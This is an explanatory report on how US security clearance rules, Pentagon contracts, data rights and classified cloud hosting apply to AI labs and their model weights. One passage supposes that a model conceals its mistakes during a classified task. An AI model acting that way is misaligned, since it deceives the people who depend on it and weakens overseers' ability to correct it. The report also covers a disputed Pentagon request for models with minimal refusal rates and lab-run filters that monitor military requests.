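The rule was still a proposal in November 2026. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, a law firm's guide, notes that the rule's effective date and its treatment of existing contracts are undecided. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a version of the 2027 defence authorisation act that would lower the threshold to $500,000, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

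If the rule takes effect, a lab could no longer avoid ownership review just by staying out of classified work. DCSA would get much of the ownership information it now gets from clearance applicants, and the Pentagon could require safeguards from a lab that had never sought access to classified information.

### Keeping foreign states out, or letting the US government in

The stated purpose of the FOCI rules is to keep foreign interests away from classified information, and on paper the barrier is strong. The rules do much less to protect what makes an AI lab valuable, because the example lab's commercial model weights and training methods are not classified. If the fund held a 25% stake, its director could attend a board discussion of the next training run and learn a great deal without breaching the agreement. The technology control plan might keep her from technical data that needs an export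 licence, but the rules don't protect trade secrets as such.

A critic might say that the rules matter more for the directors they bring in. This argument is strongest for a proxy agreement or a voting trust at a lab with a foreign majority owner, because government-approved directors would then cast most of the votes on everything from budgets to research. It is weaker for a security control agreement, which may add only one outside director. The rule doesn't let DCSA tell that director how to vote on a product or a research plan, and her special duties concern security. But she needs a clearance to keep her seat, which may make her reluctant to support the lab in a dispute with the Pentagon.

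DCSA may also lack the staff to make much use of its powers. According to Jones, DCSA told GAO in 2023 that it had the resources for only about 25 to 30% of the oversight it was required to do across all cleared companies.

The rules may matter most to a lab controlled by US shareholders when it negotiates with investors. A lab that wants classified work later has good reason to offer a foreign fund shares that carry no voting rights, board seat or veto. The fund then has less influence over the lab, and the government doesn't need to put anyone on the lab's board.

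## What cleared employees owe the government

Once the example lab has its facility clearance, the 150 employees on its classified project take on personal duties to the government, some of them lifelong. Through these duties, the government learns a lot about the employees' private lives but hardly anything about how the lab trains its models.

### From the first form to the debriefing

An engineer who needs a clearance first fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check her answers and may talk to people who know her. The eCFR text requires the lab to arrange private interviews with its employees during working hours and hand over relevant personnel and supervisory files. The interviews can include colleagues who have no clearance.

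If the engineer decides she no longer wants the clearance, the lab must report that too, along with her reason. So if she withdraws because she objects to military uses of AI, the government learns of her objection.

Before seeing anything classified, a cleared employee at an AI lab signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, with the government rather than with her employer. She promises never to give classified information to anyone not authorised to receive it. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she has to ask an authorised official before disclosing it. She also signs over to the government any money she might earn from an unauthorised disclosure. FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* notes that such a disclosure may also be a crime. The agreement doesn't cover the lab's training methods unless the government has classified them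 or is deciding whether to.

A cleared employee must report certain events in her private life for as long as she has access to classified information. The Director of National Intelligence listed these events in *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), known as SEAD 3, which applies to everyone with such access.

| Who must report | What they report |
|---|---|
| Everyone with access | Private foreign travel; close ties with foreign nationals; contact with suspected foreign spies; worrying behaviour by other cleared people |
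| Secret and Top Secret | Foreign citizenship or passports; arrests; bankruptcy or debts more than 120 days overdue; treatment for alcohol or drug problems; attempts to obtain secrets, including by journalists |
| Top Secret only | Marriage and live-in partners; foreign flatmates; foreign businesses, property and bank accounts; votes in foreign elections; unusual gains of $10,000 or more |

Before a private trip abroad, a cleared employee must submit her itinerary and wait for approval, unless her agency has waived this requirement. The agency can refuse if it considers the risk unacceptable, and she could lose her clearance if she goes anyway. This creates a lot of paperwork, since DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the cleared workforce in industry at more than 1 million people. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* gave companies until August 2022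 to begin reporting travel.

The rule on foreign contacts could be awkward at an AI lab, where many colleagues are foreign nationals. Agencies set their own rules for contacts at work, and casual public contact doesn't have to be reported. But if the engineer becomes close friends with a Canadian colleague, she must report his name, citizenship and occupation, and how often they meet. The $10,000 rule might also apply if she sells some of her shares in the lab, depending on whether officials consider the gain "unusual".

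Under continuous vetting, which has largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years, the government automatically checks criminal, financial and other records and follows up on anything that looks worrying. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* describes employees' reports about themselves and one another as also an important part of the process.

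When the engineer leaves the project, she returns any classified material and attends a debriefing on her continuing duties. She no longer has to report her holidays once her access ends, but her promise of secrecy does not expire.

### Publishing, and the Snepp case

Form 312 doesn't require employees to submit everything they write for approval, but those with access to restricted intelligence material (SCI) sign a further agreement that requires review of any writing, even a novel, that draws on that material or describes related activities. The NISPOM also forbids the lab to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract without whatever review the contract specifies.

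The leading case on enforcement is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but he published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled, six to three, that Snepp had breached a position of trust. He had to give the government all his profits from the book and submit his future writing about the agency for review. The Court reasoned that the CIA, not the author, had to judge what was safe to publish.

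The decision still stands, although the Court ruled without hearing oral argument and the three dissenting justices objected that neither statute nor contract authorised it to take the profits. It applies most clearly to a lab employee who has signed the SCI agreement, because she has made much the same promise as Snepp. The case is weaker authority against someone who has signed only Form 312, under which the government can claim the proceeds of disclosing classified information but not those of an unreviewed book that contains none.

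### What the lab reports about its staff

The lab has to report on its cleared employees as well. The eCFR text requires it to tell DCSA about adverse information, meaning anything that might count against an employee's clearance, though not rumour or innuendo. This applies even if the employee has since left. It must also report:

- suspicious contacts, such as a stranger who seems to be recruiting an employee for a foreign intelligence service
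- a refusal to sign Form 312
- a change of name or citizenship, a departure or a death
- the discipline it imposed on an employee who broke the security rules

The lab must report suspected espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion at any of its locations to the FBI in writing and send a copy to DCSA. This applies even if the suspect has no clearance.

Under the insider-threat programme, the lab has to collect and combine information that might reveal a threat from one of its people. During an investigation, it must hand over relevant records from its security, cybersecurity and human resources departments. An employee's unusual downloads and a complaint from her manager could therefore end up in the same government file.

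Employees have limited recourse if a report harms them. In *Becker v. Philco* (1967), a federal appeals court decided that a contractor couldn't be liable for defamation over a report it had to make to the government. The eCFR text cites the case to reassure companies. The protection makes sense because a lab that feared lawsuits might not report a real spy, but it also gives a lab little reason to hold back when the evidence is thin. The ban on reporting rumours helps only if someone enforces it. The government may also withhold a confidential source's name from the employee.

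### Does a clearance divide an employee's loyalty?

A cleared employee's formal duties to the government concern classified information, her own conduct and the security-related behaviour of other cleared people. Neither Form 312 nor SEAD 3 obliges her to hand over the lab's unclassified secrets, such as its training methods or its plans for the next model. These duties therefore don't support the worry that she is in effect the government's agent inside the lab.

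A cleared employee still owes the lab the same duties as any other employee, usually under a confidentiality agreement. If a DCSA official casually asks her how the lab selects its training data, her clearance doesn't require her to answer, and she might breach that agreement if she did. Federal trade-secret law protects her if she confidentially tells an official about a trade secret solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't require her to make such a report.

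A cleared employee's duties to the government and to the lab can also conflict in ways that don't cost the lab any trade secrets. If her manager asks what she learned in a classified briefing, she has to refuse unless he has the clearance and the need to know. If he asks her to keep quiet about a cleared colleague's drinking problem, SEAD 3 requires her to report it anyway.

Informal influence is harder to rule out. A clearance takes months to get and is valuable to other employers, so an engineer may hesitate to annoy the officials who can take it away. Governments have sometimes withdrawn clearances as punishment. She may also come to share the views of the people she works with, especially if the lab places her with a military unit. Such influence leaves few records, so outsiders can't easily tell how strong it is. It is a reason to worry about her judgment in a dispute between the lab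 and the Pentagon, but it isn't evidence that she passes on secrets.

### What colleagues cannot know

Suppose a cleared researcher discovers that the example lab's model, running in the Secret-level cloud, often misidentifies one type of radar. The people who could fix this are probably among the 2,850 without clearances. She can't tell them what went wrong if the explanation would reveal classified information. She might ask them to improve performance on radar in general, or build an unclassified test that shows the same fault. She would first have to check that the test doesn't reveal the secret. Her manager might have to accept her priorities without knowing the reason for them.

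The lab also can't simply assign its best people to the problem. Normally only US citizens can get a personnel clearance, although the government can give a non-citizen limited access in rare cases. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on the US law and policy site Just Security, cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates how many are ineligible, because many may have become citizens and some were presumably Americans who studied abroad. But even a naturalised citizen may face a longer investigation if she has close family in China.

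For safety research, the restrictions on publishing may matter most. If the researcher finds that the model conceals its mistakes during a classified task, she may be unable to warn other labs or even her own safety team. Form 312 doesn't stop her uncleared colleagues from publishing if they find the same behaviour in the commercial model on their own, though the lab's confidentiality rules might.

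Outside researchers can't entirely fill this gap. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, says independent testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Safety information can also be kept secret without clearances. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House's voluntary programme for testing models before release is confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results.

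A cleared employee who finds wrongdoing has lawful ways to report it. Form 312 states that it doesn't override her rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections. The lab must also tell all its staff about federal agencies' hotlines for security concerns. A separate law forbids defence contractors to punish employees for reporting violations of law on a contract, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

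A cleared employee whose evidence is classified must give it to someone with authority to receive it, which rules out a journalist. These routes are better suited to reporting a clear breach of the law than to raising a disagreement about risk. A researcher who believes the Pentagon is relying on an unreliable model might struggle to show a "specific" danger, and an inspector general might have no one who could judge her evidence.

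### Should labs vet everyone with access to a frontier model?

An engineer who can copy the weights of the lab's next commercial model might never need a clearance. This is probably the best argument for wider vetting, and recent cases have strengthened it. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, on suspicion of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. The cases show why labs worry about insiders, but they don't show whether government-style vetting would have caught either man.

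Humans First, a US advocacy group, wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, told Fox News that a spy could learn a lab's projects and partners without stealing a whole model. According to reporting that Just Security cites, Trump administration officials suggested banning foreign employees from using frontier models at US labs, but industry objections kept the ban out of a June 2026 executive order.

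A version of the ban took effect briefly anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

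Official policy has otherwise been milder. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan asked agencies to help developers protect their work from risks including insider threats. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum doesn't require lab employees to get clearances.

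An article in Just Security argues for vetting employees according to what they can access. For most staff, the check would cover only immigration status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test for cyber or weapons risks would be asked about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

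A graded system seems better than a ban on foreigners. Under a ban, labs would lose many of their best researchers, some of whom might go to China, and it would do nothing about American insiders. Kraus (2025) likewise argues in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that foreign-born researchers power the US advantage in AI. But a graded system could still drive people away if officials treated every relative in China as a warning sign.

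California law is another obstacle. A lab that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must usually tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access.

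That would solve the legal problem but create a political one. The employee couldn't respond to evidence she never saw, and the lab would find it hard to ignore a warning from an intelligence agency. Officials could then influence who trains the most capable models, even at a lab with no classified contract. Their influence would depend largely on whether a lab could reject a recommendation without losing the government's cooperation, which the memorandum leaves open.

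## What the defence contracts of AI labs give each side

The government learns a lot about a lab's owners and cleared staff from the clearance process, but little about its models. It learns some of the rest through defence contracts, in which the Pentagon pays the labs to explain what their models can do and what may come next. Besides money, the labs get military data, briefings and a say in how the Pentagon adopts AI.

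### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Each has a $200 million ceiling, which the office is not obliged to reach. The office initially committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 and a one-year extension to June 2027.

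These figures may leave out later spending. But if the payments stayed that small, a threat to cancel the agreements would hardly worry a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The labs probably valued the agreements more as a way to win larger military sales.

Biddle found in the released documents that all four agreements contain a clause on "information sharing". The Pentagon can give the labs test data for military tasks, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. Part of the stated purpose is to inform the "development / release of technologies". A military briefing might therefore influence what a lab builds or when it releases it.

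The labs agreed to provide access to their best language models and to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. They also promised briefings, which could cover how well their models perform, current or likely future uses, "or projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Because of the word "or", a lab could probably satisfy this clause with a talk about industry trends, without revealing its plans for its next model. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI.

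Some of these briefings are classified. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis. Officials who watch a lab's engineers work through one for a day could learn more about a model's weaknesses than from a written report.

The clause on risk forecasting probably gives the Pentagon the most insight into unreleased models. The labs must predict the dangers their products might pose, including those from "near-term" models and features, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". A lab can hardly forecast the risks of its next model without giving some idea of what the model will be able to do.

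Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Biddle that this arrangement is a conflict of interest. In her view, the labs have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The Brennan Center, a US legal policy institute, notes that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. But the labs know more than anyone else about their unreleased models. Because they are also trying to sell AI to the Pentagon, it would do best to use their forecasts alongside independent tests.

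The Pentagon later added items to the list of what the labs must deliver, but blacked out their descriptions before releasing the documents, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality. Outsiders therefore know quite a lot about the meetings and briefings but much less about what the labs must now deliver.

New contracts may also require contractors to provide more detail about training. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract language to carry out the Trump administration's rules against ideological bias in language models. The language allows officials to ask for information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor has 15 business days to respond if officials notify it of an apparent violation.

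The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that the White House budget office memo behind this guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow the memo for those systems where practicable. The new contract language may therefore have little effect on classified work. But a lab that sold the Pentagon only an unclassified chatbot could end up revealing more about its training than the clearance process would require.

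### OpenAI's amendment of February 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI amended its agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, which Anthropic had refused to do without contractual limits on use. The amendment also lets OpenAI's engineers work inside military organisations, including the combatant commands that run US operations around the world. The engineers can help officials set up and use the system, and will presumably see how the military uses it.

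The government blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight" in the OpenAI documents. Biddle found no such section in the documents about Google or xAI, but the Pentagon had not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than its rivals.

OpenAI published some of the terms itself. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026):

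- The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to the limits in the contract.
- The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field.
- OpenAI runs and updates its own "safety stack", meaning the filters and other controls around the model.
- OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
- OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms.

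After public criticism, OpenAI announced additions on 2 March that forbid the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the surveillance language but had not signed it.

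The contract's limits on the Pentagon depend partly on the Pentagon's own rules. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or "Department policy" requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extract gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but not for "Department policy" in general, which leaves room for dispute.

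The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept (2026) in March that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. She says this "regulation by contract" may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons.

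OpenAI's technical controls could matter more than the contract's wording. If the company really runs the filters, it can block a request without first winning an argument about the law. However, it can only judge the requests that its cleared staff or software can see, and the public can't check how many they see.

Anthropic may have had similar controls under its 2025 contract. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, Anthropic supplied a special model called Claude Gov, along with filters and engineers who could monitor requests. But thezvi had not seen the contract and didn't know whether it guaranteed this monitoring or the Pentagon simply allowed it. A lab with only informal permission could lose it as soon as a dispute begins.

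### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon released a document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they rarely decline to help with a request. The phrase appears in a list of what OpenAI had to deliver, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). This version of the contract is labelled P00003. OpenAI appears to accept an expanded version with the same label in a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026.

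OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed agreement did not include it.

The government changed its account of whether the document was the final contract. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

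News coverage up to late November 2026 doesn't appear to include the corrected document. OpenAI's account is plausible, because negotiators could easily have used the same label for a draft and the final version. But the word "active" doesn't rule out an earlier contract that contained the phrase, and only the signed documents could settle the matter. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all of its text.

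By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon wanted a model that refused as little as possible. Khlaaf interprets this as a request for a model with few or no safeguards. That may be too strong, because a lab can train a model to refuse less often and still block some requests with separate filters. But the request shows that the Pentagon was prepared to use a contract to seek changes in a model's behaviour, which it could do without getting a copy of the weights.

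### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced more agreements to use companies' AI on its classified networks. *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) names SpaceX, Nvidia and Google. The two lists are consistent because SpaceX had merged with xAI's parent company earlier in the year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some accounts add Oracle as an eighth company.

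The companies' products will run at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for systems that can store classified information. SiliconANGLE found it unclear which products the contracts cover, and The CyberWire also called the details unclear. The companies sell different products. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, are major cloud providers, while Nvidia is best known for its chips but has also released open-source language models.

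The Pentagon can download the weights of an open-source model like anyone else, under its public licence. It also depends less on any one lab now that it has several suppliers, so a lab that wants to limit military uses of its model has less bargaining power than it would as the only supplier.

### Who gets rights to the weights?

When the Pentagon pays for software, the developer normally keeps ownership and the government gets a licence. Under the standard defence procurement rules, the terms of the licence depend mainly on who paid to develop the software and whether it is a commercial product.

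| Situation | What the government normally gets | What this could mean for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The government paid for all the development | Unlimited rights to use, change and share the software | It could give the weights to a rival lab |
| Both sides paid | Rights to use, change and share it for government purposes, usually for five years, and then unlimited rights | It could hire another company to run the weights for the Pentagon |
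| The developer paid, and the software isn't a commercial product | Restricted rights, roughly to use it on one computer at a time, with limited copying and sharing | It could run and alter its copy, but rarely pass it on |
| The software is a commercial product | The seller's usual licence, if it is lawful and meets the government's needs | It would usually get access through an interface |

Even with unlimited rights to use a model, the Pentagon couldn't run it without getting the weights, either from the lab or in some other way. The list of deliverables therefore matters as much as the licence, but the government has blacked out part of that list for all four labs.

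Model weights are also hard to classify under rules that distinguish computer programs from databases and other technical data. A weight file is a collection of numbers, but together with the right software it works as a program. A lab and the Pentagon could reasonably disagree about which rules apply, so both would benefit from a contract that mentions weights explicitly.

Most large commercial models would fall into the last row of the table. The terms that OpenAI offers government buyers through Carahsoft, a reseller, forbid them to reverse engineer its services or to extract data except as the service allows. OpenAI's standard business terms let customers keep their rights in what they type and own the model's replies. If the Pentagon bought on such terms, it would own a report that an analyst produced with the model, but not the model's weights.

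The 2025 agreements may have different terms because they are "other transaction" agreements, which let the parties negotiate their own data rights. The Pentagon might accept fewer rights to attract a lab that rarely works with governments, or pay extra for more. These terms might not be in the main agreement. For example, the Department of Energy's 2026 sample agreement for its Genesis Mission, a research programme, leaves the division of intellectual property to a separate project agreement.

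None of the clauses The Intercept has reported from the released documents gives the Pentagon a right to a copy of a lab's weights, but the redactions are too extensive to rule out a clause that does. The labs promise access to their models, which they can provide through an interface. OpenAI's published terms also suggest that it keeps control of its models, because it deploys them only in the cloud and runs its own safety controls.

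### The problem of fine-tuned models

Data rights become harder to sort out when the government pays a lab to adapt an existing model. Suppose the example lab spent $500 million of its own money on its 500-billion-parameter model. The Pentagon then pays it $5 million to train the model further on military radar reports (fine-tuning). If this changes every parameter, the lab ends up with a new 1-terabyte file that both sides have paid for.

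Under the standard rules, the Pentagon could claim government purpose rights in the new file even though the lab paid 99% of the total cost, because mixed funding doesn't require the government to pay any particular share. The lab's better argument is that the original model existed before the contract and remains private. The Pentagon might accept this and still claim rights in the new version, which would contain nearly everything valuable in the original.

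The lab could avoid much of the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing the results of the new training in a separate file, called an adapter. An adapter with 5 billion numbers of 2 bytes each would take up 10 gigabytes, 1% of the size of the original. The Pentagon might get unlimited rights in the adapter because it paid for it, but couldn't use the adapter without the original model. Separate files would also make it easier to show who paid for which part.

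The Pentagon might also claim an interest in a model because it supplied the training data. Some jurisdictions may recognise such an interest, according to a comment in Microsoft's template agreement for sharing data. The template deals with this through a licence, worded so that neither side admits the interest exists. It also states that the provider gains no rights in other models that the user develops with the trained one. A lab that fine-tunes a model for the Pentagon would want similar protection, since it might use what it learned to improve its commercial products.

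### Testing models before release

Officials can also learn about a lab's models without buying anything. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed.

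President Trump gave the NSA a larger role with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order lets labs volunteer an advanced model for government testing for up to 30 days before its release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, and the NSA's director controls the final designation, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

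The order still gives officials some leverage. They help choose the "trusted partners" that get a model before the public does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such powers against companies it is in conflict with. A lab could avoid this by staying out of the programme, but might then worry about its other dealings with the government.

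The White House had finalised the testing framework by 4 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Lawmakers were already criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

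Under the terms OpenAI announced in March, the NSA can't use the company's services for intelligence work without a new agreement. But if OpenAI joined the testing programme, the NSA could examine the company's models before their public release, though it would probably learn little about how OpenAI trained them.

Keeping the tests secret could limit their value for safety. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects labs to learn their own scores but warns that developers without clearances may not. She also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The government has a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because hackers could otherwise work out which attacks the tests can detect, but that reason is weaker for a general summary of the results.

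It is still unclear which agency will lead testing in the long run. OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly through the Commerce Department's centre, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (26 November 2026). A civilian centre could probably publish more of its findings for other labs and outside researchers to learn from. The NSA knows more about real cyberattacks, but a lab that gives it early access also shows its unreleased model to an intelligence agency that may want to use it.

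## Where the model runs: accredited clouds and who holds the weights

A contract can promise the Pentagon the use of a model without mentioning the weights. But classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a lab can't serve them from its ordinary data centres. The weights have to be loaded onto machines inside those networks, and whoever runs the machines has custody of the weights.

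### How officials approve a cloud

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an "impact level" based mainly on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled drawings. Level 5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified data up to Secret. The published scale traditionally ended at Level 6 because intelligence agencies approve Top Secret clouds under their own rules, but officials and companies now often call the Top Secret tier Level 7.

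A model approved at a high level may therefore still be limited to unclassified data. Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. Neither level allows classified data. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for more than three million employees, is also unclassified. When OpenAI joined it in February 2026, the company said classified networks would need a separate agreement, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.

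An agency needs two approvals before it can run a model in a provider's cloud. First, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, gives the cloud a provisional authorisation at a stated impact level. The agency that wants to use the cloud then needs an authority to operate for the particular system it builds there. A senior official at that agency, called the authorising official, reviews an assessment of the system's defences, decides whether to approve it and accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. The approval usually has conditions and often a time limit of up to three years. If a lab keeps a classified computer on its own premises, DCSA normally decides whether to authorise it.

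The application includes network diagrams, component lists and security scan results, so the authorising official learns a lot about the software around the weights. If the example lab runs its own service in the cloud, it has to supply much of this information itself, but it doesn't have to explain how it trained the model. The official can also withdraw the approval, which would force everyone to stop using the system even though the weights were untouched.

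People may also handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in a facility that an intelligence agency has accredited, under standards that cover walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. Phones generally stay outside. A data centre that holds SCI must meet these standards, and so must any office from which the lab's engineers log in to it. Security staff generally treat a drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified system, so a lab that delivers its weights on a drive is unlikely to get the drive back.

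The lab's own clearance can also take a long time. According to the court's order, DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The example lab might need only about seven months for a Secret one.

### Who controls a commercial classified region

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud services for classified work. The provider usually owns the hardware and owns or leases the building, although Amazon built its first Top Secret region on the CIA's premises, according to press reports at the time. Private employees with clearances operate these clouds. The government controls the classified network that connects users to them and decides who may have access.

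The cloud provider's operators manage the hardware and the software that divides it among customers. Each customer's administrators control what that customer has rented, including its storage, its programs and the list of people who can log in. The customer may be an agency, a contractor or the lab itself.

Control of the encryption keys is similarly divided. Providers keep keys in tamper-resistant devices and let the customer decide who may use them. An agency that "holds its own keys" this way can lock the provider out of its stored documents, but those keys may not control access to the model. According to Amazon's public documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, Amazon copies a developer's model into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer can't enter those accounts or see customers' prompts, and customers get the model's answers but not its weights.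 If a classified region works the same way, a few Amazon employees, rather than the lab or the agency, have custody of the weights there.

### Four places for the example lab's terabyte

The table shows what each party could do technically with the example lab's 1-terabyte copy. A contract may forbid some of it.

| Layout | Who could read, copy or alter the file | Who could stop the model | What the lab could see |
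|---|---|---|---|
| The lab runs a service in an accredited cloud | The lab's cleared administrators, and possibly the provider's operators | The lab, the provider or the authorising official | Prompts and logs, if its cleared staff have permission |
| The cloud provider hosts the model | The provider's model team | The provider or the authorising official | Probably nothing unless the provider or agency shares it |
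| An integrator offers the model inside its own product | The integrator if it has the file, otherwise the cloud provider | The integrator, the provider or the authorising official | Whatever the integrator or agency shares |
| The government owns the machines | Government administrators, unless the hardware locks them out | The government | Whatever its cleared staff see on visits |

Altering a model takes more skill than copying it. An administrator with write access to the model's file could replace it with a damaged version, but retraining the model to behave differently also requires suitable software, computing power and engineers.

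OpenAI's February 2026 terms are the closest public match to a lab-run service. OpenAI says its control of the filters lets it independently verify whether the Pentagon respects its limits. The published terms don't identify the cloud or who controls the encryption keys. If the example lab used this layout, its staff could shut down the model or replace it with a newer one. This layout would give the lab the most leverage, which is presumably why a military customer might dislike it.

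OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on the device itself. That seems too strong. The rule does keep the weights off drones, which an enemy could capture, but a model in a data centre could still select targets for a weapon with a reliable data link. OpenAI therefore depends on its filters and the contract to prevent that use.

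When a cloud provider hosts the model, the lab may have nothing more to do after delivering the weights. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read the agencies' files but didn't learn from them. In April 2025, Microsoft announced that its OpenAI service was approved for every US classification level. This was consistent with OpenAI's earlier policy of sharing unreleased weights only with Microsoft, since no other company had to receive them. The example lab would likewise have to trust its provider, and would have few ways to check how many copies of the weights existed.

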